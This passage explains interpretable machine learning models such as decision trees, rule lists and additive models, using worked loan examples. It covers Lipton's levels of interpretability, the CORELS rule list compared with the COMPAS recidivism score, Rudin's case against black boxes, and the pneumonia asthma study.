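# Transparent learning models such as decision trees and rule lists, and neural networks built on their structure

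## What makes a learned model transparent

Machine learning fits a model to past examples so that the model can predict new cases. A bank with records of old loans can fit one that takes an applicant's income and payment history and predicts whether the applicant will repay or default. A fitted model is transparent if it is short enough, and its parts are plain enough, for a person to follow the whole computation from input to prediction. The best-known kinds are small decision trees, rule lists, rule sets and additive models. Morgan and Sonquist published the first algorithm for growing decision trees in 1963. Neural networks, which current image and language systems use, often consist of billions of numerical weights, and hardly any of those weights has a meaning a person can state.

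Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that most methods predict about equally well on tabular data, where each column is a named quantity such as age or income, and that neural networks generally have no advantage there. They write that networks do predict better on images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. This is a reason to build the structure of a tree or a rule list into a network when someone wants a readable model of images or text.

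### Four kinds of readable model

Eight invented loan applicants are enough to show how each kind of model works.

| Applicant | Income (thousands a year) | Missed payments last year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 22 | 0 | default |
| Ben | 31 | 3 | default |
| Carla | 35 | 0 | repaid |
| Dev | 42 | 2 | default |
| Ema | 48 | 1 | repaid |
| Farid | 55 | 0 | repaid |
| Grace | 60 | 2 | default |
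| Hugo | 75 | 1 | repaid |

A decision tree is a branching sequence of questions, each usually about one column. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. The usual way to grow a tree is to try every possible question, keep the one that sorts the examples best, and repeat the search within each resulting group. CART, an algorithm that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, measures the sorting by Gini impurity, the chance of mislabelling a random member of a group if the label is also picked at random, in the group's own proportions. If a share p of the group repaid, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². Four of the eight applicants repaid, so the starting impurity is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, the highest possible with two outcomes.

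One possible first question is "Did the applicant miss two or more payments?" Ben, Dev and Grace did, and all three defaulted, so their group has impurity 0. Of the other five, four repaid and one defaulted, so their group has impurity 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. Weighting each group by its size gives (3/8 × 0) + (5/8 × 0.32) = 0.20. The best question about income, with a threshold of 33, puts two defaulters on one side and four repayers and two defaulters on the other, for a weighted impurity of 0.33. The question about missed payments has the lower impurity, so it goes at the top of the tree. Among the five applicants who remain, only Ada defaulted, and an income threshold of 30 separates her from the rest. The finished tree has two questions and three leaves, and it fits all eight cases.

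CART takes the best question available at each point and never goes back to replace a bad one. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can make a tree less accurate, using a dataset about survival after a heart attack. CART splits first on a score for the motion of the heart wall, which is the best single question. A clearly more accurate tree uses different thresholds for that score depending on whether the patient has fluid around the heart. Rudin and colleagues report that on Monk 2, a standard test problem, CART grew a tree with 16 leaves that got 69.4% of new cases right. GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best trade-off between accuracy and size, found one with 9 leaves that got 73.1% right. Such searches take a lot of computation, though. In 2021 they could handle thousands of rows and some tens of yes-or-no columns in about ten minutes.

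The loan tree translates directly into a rule list:

- If the applicant missed two or more payments, predict default.
- Otherwise, if income is below 30 thousand, predict default.
- Otherwise, predict repayment.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) defines a rule list as a series of "if p, then predict q" rules, followed by a default rule whose condition is always true. The prediction comes from the first rule whose condition holds. Every rule list is a decision tree that branches on one side only, and writing out each path from the top of a tree to a leaf turns any tree into a rule list. A rule's meaning depends on the rules before it. The tenth rule, for example, covers only the cases to which none of the first nine applied.

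The rules in a rule set have no order. *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses rule sets in which "and" joins the conditions within a rule and "or" joins the rules. In the loan example, such a rule set could predict default if the applicant missed two or more payments, or if income is below 30 thousand. A model can also combine rules by adding points. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a screening score for sleep apnoea that gives 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 are sent for a test. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and is sent for the test, but without high blood pressure she would score −2 and would not be.

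The point score is already a simple additive model, a model that sums separate contributions, each of which depends on one column or one pair of columns. In symbols,

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve for one column, and g is a fixed function that, for yes-or-no outcomes, links the sum to a probability. For the loans, let income contribute −3 below 30 thousand, +1 from 30 to 50 and +2 from 50 upwards, and let missed payments contribute +1 for none, 0 for one and −3 for two or more. A total above zero predicts repayment. Grace gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the model predicts default, and the other seven predictions are right as well. In practice the contributions are usually curves or fine staircases, and the reader looks at one graph per column. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on additive models for survival analysis,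 makes this the test of a "glass-box" model: a collection of simple plots has to describe it completely.

Additive form limits what a model can express. Two missed payments take three points off both Grace's score and Dev's, whatever their incomes. A tree can treat missed payments differently for rich and poor applicants. To do the same, an additive model needs an extra term for the pair of features, f(xᵢ, xⱼ). *InterpretML* (2019) describes a software package for additive models that includes such terms alongside the single-feature curves.

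### Why gradient descent fails on a yes-or-no question

A neural network is a set of small arithmetic units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve; the result becomes an input to the next layer, until the last layer yields the prediction. Training usually begins with random weights. A loss function scores how far the network's predictions lie from the true outcomes. A procedure with the name backpropagation then works backwards from the last layer and computes the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L,

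w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The method depends on small changes in a weight having small effects. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Sigmoid neurons* gives the counterexample of a unit whose output is either 0 or 1. A slight change in one weight may flip that output and disrupt everything computed after it. Most slight changes don't affect the output at all, which is the bigger problem for decision trees.

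Each question in a tree is an on-off unit of this sort. Marton and colleagues write it as a step function, equal to 1 if x ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, where x is the applicant's value and τ the threshold. If training starts with the income threshold of the loan tree at 50 instead of 30, two of the five applicants who reach that question, Carla (35) and Ema (48), fall on the wrong side. The threshold should be lower, but moving it from 50 to 49.9 changes nobody's prediction, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The number of errors is 2 for every threshold above 48 and up to 55, then drops to 1 at 48 and to 0 at 35. A graph of the errors against the threshold is flat except at these jumps, where no gradient exists, so gradient descent has no signal for adjusting the threshold.

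Besides the threshold, the choice of column for each question is also a difficulty, because a tree cannot move from "income" to "missed payments" in small steps. The labels in its leaves, such as "default", cannot be changed gradually either. Rule sets have the same problem because a condition is either in a rule or not, which Wang and colleagues write as a weight of 1 or 0.

One remedy is to replace the step with a smooth curve. This soft split gives each applicant a probability of "yes", for example 1/(1 + e^−(x − τ)). With the threshold at 50, Ema's probability of passing is 0.12; at 49 it is 0.27. The loss now changes with the threshold, so gradient descent can work. But predictions are harder to check, because an applicant no longer goes down one branch, and the reader has to follow both and weight the results. Another remedy keeps the step for predictions and uses the curve only to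 compute gradients. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, still has to use a method of this second kind because the gradient of a step function is zero.

### Lipton's three levels

Whether a tree or a network counts as transparent depends on which properties one requires of it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for repeatedly calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three such properties.

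Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that produces the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as a tree's question about blood pressure does. A tree whose questions concern anonymous columns ("is V17 above 0.3?") is not decomposable, even if it is tiny. Lipton also warns against trusting the parts too readily. In a linear model, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other columns record old age, infancy or weak immunity.

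Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Later writers often use the term more loosely. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), for example, applies it to any model whose route from input to output is clear, such as one that finds the most similar past case and copies its label.

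Applied to the models above, Lipton's definitions give roughly the following.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | if shallow | if the columns have plain meanings | little with greedy growth, more with exact search |
| Rule list | if short | partly, since each rule depends on those above it | as for trees |
| Rule set | if it has few rules | if the columns have plain meanings | as for trees |
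| Additive model | if it has few contributions | yes, one graph for each contribution | depends on the fitting method |
| Neural network | only if very small | rarely, since hidden units lack a stated meaning | no |

Most of the entries under simulatability concern a model's size, which is also the subject of Lipton's best-known warning. He denies that trees, rule-based systems or linear models are inherently interpretable, and suggests that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. A full tree with d levels of questions contains 2ᵈ − 1 questions, so a tree with 20 levels contains more than a million, although a decision about one applicant uses only 20 of them. A clerk could check that decision in a few minutes and have no idea how the tree treats anybody else, which is why Lipton separates the size of a model from the work needed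 for one prediction. By contrast, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has just 13 parameters, and the clerk could compute its output with a pocket calculator.

The clerk would not know what the three hidden units stand for, so the little network is simulatable but not decomposable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's wording does not imply this, and the difference matters for neural networks structured like trees, because a reader may find the structure easy to trace but the individual questions meaningless. Models that are decomposable but not simulatable are also common. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) classes trees with a small linear formula in each leaf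 as decomposable at any size, but simulatable only when they are not too deep. Researchers who want simulatable trees still have to restrict them, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, does so by capping their depth.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

Rudin and colleagues define a black box as a formula that is too complicated for any human to understand or that its owner keeps secret. A secret formula is a black box however simple it is, so even the three-line loan list would be one to every applicant if the bank refused to publish it.

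People who have to work with a black box often turn to post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training. Lipton lists several kinds: a text that justifies the prediction, a map of the pixels to which an image classifier is most sensitive, a set of similar past cases, or a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. These explanations let people keep the accurate model. Lipton adds that people's explanations of their own decisions are also post hoc, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. He warns that admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" for choices that often disguised discrimination, and that optimizing machine explanations for plausibility could have the same result.

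A simple model that imitates a black box can also give the wrong reasons for its decisions. Suppose the bank decides with a neural network, and an auditor trains a small tree to reproduce the network's outputs. The tree agrees with the network on seven of the eight applicants, so its fidelity is 87.5%. For Grace, the network predicts repayment, but the tree predicts default because she missed two payments. An auditor who relied on the tree would be explaining a decision the bank never made. The tree's reasons may be wrong for the other seven applicants too, because the network may reach the same answers using something in the records that the tree does not use, such as a postcode. Such gaps are one reason Rudin argues against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

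When the bank uses the tree to explain the network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and every disagreement with the network counts against it. If the bank switches the network off and lets the tree decide, the same tree becomes a transparent model. Its fidelity to the network no longer matters, only how often its predictions are right. Rudin and colleagues observe that a perfect imitation would make the black box pointless, since the explanation could replace it.

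## A three-rule list compared with a commercial risk score

COMPAS is a score that estimates a person's risk of recidivism, or reoffending. Courts in the United States use it in decisions about bail and parole. Northpointe, now Equivant, sells the software and keeps the formula secret. Most defendants in a county that uses COMPAS fill in a questionnaire when they are booked into jail. The software turns their answers into a number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to Angelino and colleagues, there are more than 130 questions. A sample questionnaire includes questions about how often the person has moved in the last twelve months, whether drugs are easy to get in the neighbourhood and whether the person's mother was ever arrested.

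In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to get a high score and then not reoffend, while white defendants were more likely to get a low score and then reoffend. Nobody outside the company could say what in the formula produced this difference. ProPublica released its data, so other researchers could check whether a court needs a secret formula.

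### The three rules

Angelino and colleagues used the data to test CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), their algorithm for finding short rule lists. In most of their runs it found the following list, or the same rules in another order:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
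- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Two invented defendants show how the list works. Ivo is 19 and has no prior offences. The first rule applies to him, so the list predicts a new charge. Jana is 34 and has three prior offences. She is too old for the first two rules and one offence short of the third, so the list predicts no new charge. Anyone can repeat this in a few seconds. Ivo's lawyer can immediately object that he has a clean record and that a woman of 19 with the same record would get the opposite prediction.

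The accuracy figures come from 6,907 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. ProPublica's two-year file contains 7,214 people, but the other 307 had missing data. Recidivism means being charged with a new crime within two years of the assessment. This includes charges later dismissed and excludes crimes the police never connected to anyone. Angelino and colleagues split the people into ten parts, ran CORELS on nine of them to find a rule list, tested the list on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of recidivism, as ProPublica had.

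| Model | What it needs to know | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over the ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | more than 130 answers | 66.0% | 1.9 points |
| CORELS rule lists | age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| "No" for everybody | nothing | about 54% | |

The CORELS figure is an average over ten lists. About three of the ten had a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A near-identical list that often appears in print has 21 to 23 as the age range in its second rule, and the accuracy figures do not apply to that list. The half-point advantage over COMPAS is too small to be meaningful, since each test contained only about 690 people and chance alone would make the results vary by nearly two points. The two models appear to be equally accurate, and both are wrong for about one person in three.

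They may also be less useful than the last row of the table suggests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that a mistake with the cutoff for assessment dates left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year file, 45.1% of people instead of 36.2%. The mistake has little effect on the overall accuracy of COMPAS. But in the corrected data, predicting "no" for everybody would be right 63.8% of the time, only about two points less often than COMPAS. A court couldn't use that prediction, because it would never identify anybody as a risk, but its accuracy shows how little information either model has to predict from. CORELS would have to be run again on the corrected data to find out how well its lists do there.

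Angelino and colleagues ran eight other algorithms on the same prediction problem, including random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other algorithms received the same coarse yes-or-no columns as CORELS, such as "aged 21 or 22" or "more than three prior offences", and so could not use a defendant's exact age or number of offences. The comparison with COMPAS avoids this weakness, because COMPAS could use all its own questions and still did no better.

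Like COMPAS, the CORELS lists wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones, and more often miss white defendants who go on to reoffend. The lists in the table were built without race as an input, and when Angelino and colleagues added it in a separate run, none of the optimal lists used it. Because the lists have only three inputs, the likely cause is easy to find. The black defendants in the data tend to be younger and have longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white defendants. People can disagree about whether a court should rely on such counts. Angelino and colleagues don't claim that their lists are fair, only that fairness is much easier to argue about when everyone can read the model.

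### How a search can prove that no better list exists

CORELS gives every rule list a penalty score on the training data,

R = ℓ + λK

where ℓ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is the price of a rule. For the recidivism lists λ was 0.005. An additional rule therefore has to correct at least half a percent of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217, to be worth its price. The optimal list is the one with the lowest R.

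Angelino and colleagues combined 13 yes-or-no columns into about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These conditions can form about 5 × 10²⁰ lists of up to ten rules, and a laptop would need 21 million years to evaluate them all.

Branch-and-bound search skips most of this work. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and calculates a lower bound on R for any completed version of each unfinished list. The first rule that applies to a case decides it, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistakes. The bound is therefore the unfinished list's mistakes plus the penalty for its rules. If the bound is no lower than the R of the best complete list found so far, the algorithm can discard the unfinished list and every list that begins with it.

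We can do this by hand for the eight loan applicants from the previous section. Suppose each rule adds 0.05 to R and each condition uses only one column. The loan list, which first checks for two or more missed payments and then for an income below 30 thousand, has two rules and makes no mistakes, so its R is 0.10. Another list might begin with "if income is below 50 thousand, predict default". This rule applies to five applicants and misclassifies Carla and Ema, so the lower bound for any list that begins with it is 2/8 + 0.05 = 0.30. No such list can beat 0.10, whatever rules come next.

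In any list with two or more rules, the rules alone add at least 0.10 to R, so R cannot be lower than 0.10. A single mistake adds 1/8 = 0.125, so a list with one rule could have a lower R only if it made no mistakes. That is impossible, because no question about one column separates the defaulters from the others. A list with no rules gets four applicants wrong, so its R is 4/8 = 0.5. No list therefore has an R below 0.10, and Angelino and colleagues call this kind of proof a certificate of optimality.

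The certificate holds only for the conditions the search was allowed to use. If a condition may join two columns with "and", a list with one rule is enough. It predicts repayment if income is at least 30 thousand and the applicant missed fewer than two payments, and default otherwise. It makes no mistakes, and its R is 0.05.

The basic bound was not enough for the Broward data. The most valuable addition uses people who are identical in every column but have different outcomes. If one of two such people reoffends and the other does not, every model gets at least one of them wrong, so the algorithm can add that unavoidable mistake to the bound before it has written any rule for them. Without this step, the search used about 250 gigabytes of memory and still had not finished. CORELS also keeps only the best ordering of any given set of rules. With all its shortcuts, it examined about 28 million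 unfinished lists. It found the best list within about a second and spent most of a minute proving that no other list was better.

The proof covers only the training data, so it doesn't guarantee anything about new defendants. R also treats a false alarm and a missed reoffender as equally bad, which few judges or defendants would accept. Angelino and colleagues write that the lists cannot be used to make policy, because they ignore that some errors are worse than others and do not describe causes. The proof does make a poor result easier to diagnose. If a greedy method such as CART produces a poor tree, either it searched badly or no small tree predicts well. If CORELS finishes with a poor list, then no short list predicts well, at least with the columns it was given.

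### What an auditor can find

The argument that important decisions call for readable models is older than CORELS. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 book chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank answers that this is impossible because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

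Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, this happens. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may be able to read it and discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born in or used to live in poor areas. They are right to say only that the auditor "may" discover this. The auditor has to know which addresses are in poor areas and find the question about addresses, which could take a long time in a tree with thousands of questions. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, later discussed the same passage in relation to systems whose failure could kill people.

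Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want algorithms with social duties to be predictable to the people they govern, and compare this to the legal principle that judges should follow precedent. People can only plan their lives and write contracts if they know how a court will decide. They list predictability as a separate requirement and never say that decision trees meet it better, though later accounts sometimes present it as a second argument for trees.

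Chris Santos-Lang, by contrast, prefers neural networks and genetic algorithms because, in his view, a society's norms have to stay open to revision. This is a fair warning against permanently building today's ideas of good conduct into machines, but it is a weak answer to the mortgage case. A bank that can read its rules can also rewrite them when norms change, and people can more easily notice that a rule has become unacceptable if they can see it.

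### Rudin's argument

The best-known case against black boxes is by Cynthia Rudin, one of the inventors of CORELS. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is concerned with decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as those about bail, medical treatment and loans. Put as premises and a conclusion, her argument runs roughly like this:

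1. An explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it.
2. Complicated models invite mistakes by the people who operate them.
3. When the data consist of meaningful, structured columns, a transparent model usually loses little or no accuracy.
4. So anyone who wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision should have to justify it.

The claim about explanations follows because a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. An imitation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant cannot know which group his case belongs to. Even where the outputs match, the reasons may differ. Rudin's example is COMPAS. ProPublica's reporters fitted a simple linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not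 seem to be linear, and may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

This criticism applies to ProPublica's account of how the score works, but not to its finding of unequal error rates, because one can count wrong predictions without knowing the formula. Outsiders can therefore measure how a black box affects people even if the premise about faithfulness is true, though they can't reliably explain why it has those effects.

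A longer form is more likely to contain a typing error. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of containing one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on the form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin says only that more than half of the forms would have an error. At the same error rate, a form with three entries would have an error about 3% of the time. Rudin writes that typing errors in COMPAS forms seem to be common and have sometimes decided whether a person got bail.

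The 73% is not the share of people who get a wrong score, because one wrong answer among 130 may hardly matter. In a three-rule list, a single wrong digit can reverse the prediction. If a clerk types 29 for Ivo's age, he goes from high risk to low. Officials can make mistakes even with a short form. Angelino and colleagues mention that the public-safety assessment, a public score with only nine factors, was miscalculated in serious criminal trials. The stronger advantage of the short list is that mistakes are easy to catch. Ivo or his lawyer can check three facts against the record and redo the prediction. They can't redo a prediction made with a secret formula, even if all 130 answers are right.

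Secrecy also makes it harder for judges to know what the COMPAS score leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes the seriousness of the crime will give it too little weight. The three-rule list also leaves it out, but a judge can see that by reading the rules.

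Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS is an odd example of a black box. Experts designed it by hand, without machine learning, and its documentation indicates that people could understand it if the company published it. The Broward comparison therefore shows that a public model can replace a secret one, but not that a short list can replace a model too complicated to understand, which the premise about accuracy requires.

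Rudin gives other cases in which the choice of algorithm made little difference to accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results mattered more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that transparent models predicted just as well, and that an additive model she helped build won one of the prizes. She also cites studies of medical records in which logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, did as well as deep neural networks.

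These are mostly her own projects, not a random sample. Comparisons on many datasets are a better test, and some come up later with neural networks that learn rules. Still, she has a reasonable explanation for why other researchers report larger gaps. Journals and conferences prefer papers in which a new method wins, so authors have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the older ones.

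Rudin acknowledges that transparent models take more computing and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organizations have nobody with the training to build them. She argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That may be true for society as a whole, but the company that pays the analyst often isn't the one harmed by the flaw. Rudin makes this point herself about COMPAS, where a typing error may keep a prisoner in jail for years while the seller loses nothing.

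Sellers of risk scores argue against openness on the grounds that people would game a public formula. Rudin answers that the only way to game a well-designed score is to improve. Someone who pays off debts to get a better credit score really has become a better borrower. The Broward rules are an easy case for her because people can't change their age or past offences. Her answer is less convincing when a model relies on signs that are easy to fake, such as the wording of a tax return, and such signs may well be good predictors.

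### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a transparent model performs equally well. The milder one would let organizations use a black box if they also reported how accurate transparent models are on the same task. Buyers and the public could then judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of transparency.

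Both rules would make sellers at least try a transparent model. Under the stricter one, they would also lose a source of income, since no one pays a licence fee per prediction for a three-rule list. Rudin suggests paying a lump sum to develop such models and then publishing them. She accepts that a rule applied too widely could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would do good.

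She contrasts this with the European Union's data protection law, which on her reading requires only an explanation of automated decisions. She found it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model, so a company could comply by giving a plausible but inaccurate one.

The phrase "equally well" in the stricter proposal is hard to apply. In Broward County the two models were half a point apart, and the results varied by nearly two points from one test to the next. A regulator would have to decide how large a gap counts, on which data and by which measure, and a company that wanted to keep its black box would have good reason to dispute each choice. The company could also do a poor job of building the transparent model. The milder proposal has the same weakness, although Rudin expects public reports to expose careless work to criticism.

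### Why a simple model may be there to find

Rudin argues that simple models can work well for crime, credit and power cables because the data often leave room for many good models, and some of those are likely to be simple. She doesn't claim that all three follow simple laws, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one. If the best model has error E and ε is a small acceptable increase, the set contains every model with error at most E + ε. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that finite, uncertain data often allow many models with nearly the same accuracy but different predictions. If there are enough of these models and they differ enough, she reasons, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them well, and those functions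 then belong to the Rashomon set too.

When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and prior offences in the Broward data, it found the same list in all ten runs. The list predicts a new charge if the person has more than three prior offences, or is under 25 and has two or three. Otherwise it predicts none. This list is also about as accurate as COMPAS, and so is a formula Dressel and Farid published in 2018 that uses age and prior convictions. But the two-column list predicts no new charge for Ivo, while the three-column list predicts one.

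Rudin sees such a choice of models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them or add their own requirements without losing accuracy. Ivo might disagree, since whether the court treats him as dangerous depends on which of two equally accurate lists somebody preferred, and the data can't settle which one to use. With a transparent model, people can at least see that there was a choice, whereas with COMPAS nobody outside the company would know that another version might have let him go.

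The set should be large when much of the outcome depends on things missing from the data. Whether a person is charged again depends on friends, work, luck and the police, and the data includes little of that. Many people with the same age and record have different outcomes, which limits how accurate any model can be. If a crude model is already close to that limit, a refined one can't be much more accurate. Rudin says one practical sign of a large set is that very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy on the same data, as they did in Broward County.

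This argument is a conjecture: Rudin writes that she suspects large Rashomon sets are common, and the formal work behind the argument was still in progress when she published it. The weak step is inferring that a simple model exists because many models do equally well. Networks that start from different random weights can be equally good at recognizing birds in photographs and still disagree on individual pictures, so that problem also has a large Rashomon set. This is no reason to expect the set to include a short list of rules about single pixels. The set is likely to contain a simple model when such a model can express most of what is predictable in the data, and the number of complicated models that do equally well is only indirect evidence of that.

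### The objection that the tasks were easy

Some researchers who hope to understand much larger neural networks object that Rudin's examples are simple-looking tasks with few inputs. They agree that people should use transparent models for such tasks, but see no reason to expect the same result for image classification or speech recognition, let alone for more general systems.

In the Broward study, CORELS worked with 13 yes-or-no columns, and the best list needed three facts about a person. By comparison, a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS is not designed for raw images, and that it could struggle to prove that a list is optimal when many relevant columns are closely correlated. Even among problems with tabular data, recidivism is an easy case for a simple model, because no known model predicts it well.

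The objection succeeds against anyone who cites COMPAS as evidence that readable models can match neural networks in general. But Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful columns, which courts, banks and many hospital wards use, and she grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Her proposals for regulators still stand, because they apply only where someone has found an equally accurate transparent model.

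For images, Rudin replies that what counts as interpretable differs between fields, and that a short list of pixels was never a sensible goal. When bird experts explain an identification, they point to the head or the throat and say what it resembles. A network can be built to work in a similar way, by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adding up the similarities. She reports that these prototype networks, which a later section describes, have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

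"Transparent" has a different meaning in this reply. Anyone can work through every step of the three Broward rules. In a prototype network, a reader can follow the final sum, but a deep network still computes how similar two throats are. Angelino and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for CORELS, in which separate classifiers first process the parts of an image and a rule list then combines their results. The list would be as readable as the one for Ivo and Jana, provided that the reader trusts the classifiers that supply its facts.

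## The pneumonia study and additive models

In the 1990s, researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. They chose a readable model even though they believed a neural network was more accurate, whereas a court in Broward County could have switched to the readable lists without losing accuracy.

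*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, asthma, breathing rate and blood tests. The models learned from 9,847 patients and made predictions for the other 4,352. The methods included logistic regression, a program that learned if-then rules, and a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

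*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the rule learner worked. One program generated many plausible rules, for example that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk. A second program selected the rules with the lowest total penalty for errors on the training data, using penalties the researchers had set. When a missed death carried no greater penalty than a needless admission, the selected rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but they classed 422 of the 451 patients who died as low risk. When the penalty for a missed death was 30 times as large, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients classed as low risk died, which met the 1% death rate the project's doctors had asked for.

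On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective enough to lower their death rate below that of other patients. Without hospital treatment, they would have been at much higher risk than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

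The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as leaving out the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially intensive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could see the weight and change it.

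### How much accuracy they gave up

Caruana and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

The 1997 comparison casts doubt on even that small gap. Cooper and colleagues measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, and the rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. No method differed significantly from logistic regression. They estimated that establishing such differences would require at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million for some pairs of models.

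The larger gap probably comes from the project's second dataset, of 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, tested 11 models on it, and a neural network best predicted death and severe complications. They then estimated how the network would affect costs and the quality of care, so members of the project still thought it might be useful. Doctors already had a simpler tool. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used data on 14,199 inpatients, probably the same ones, to derive a rule that sorts patients into five classes.

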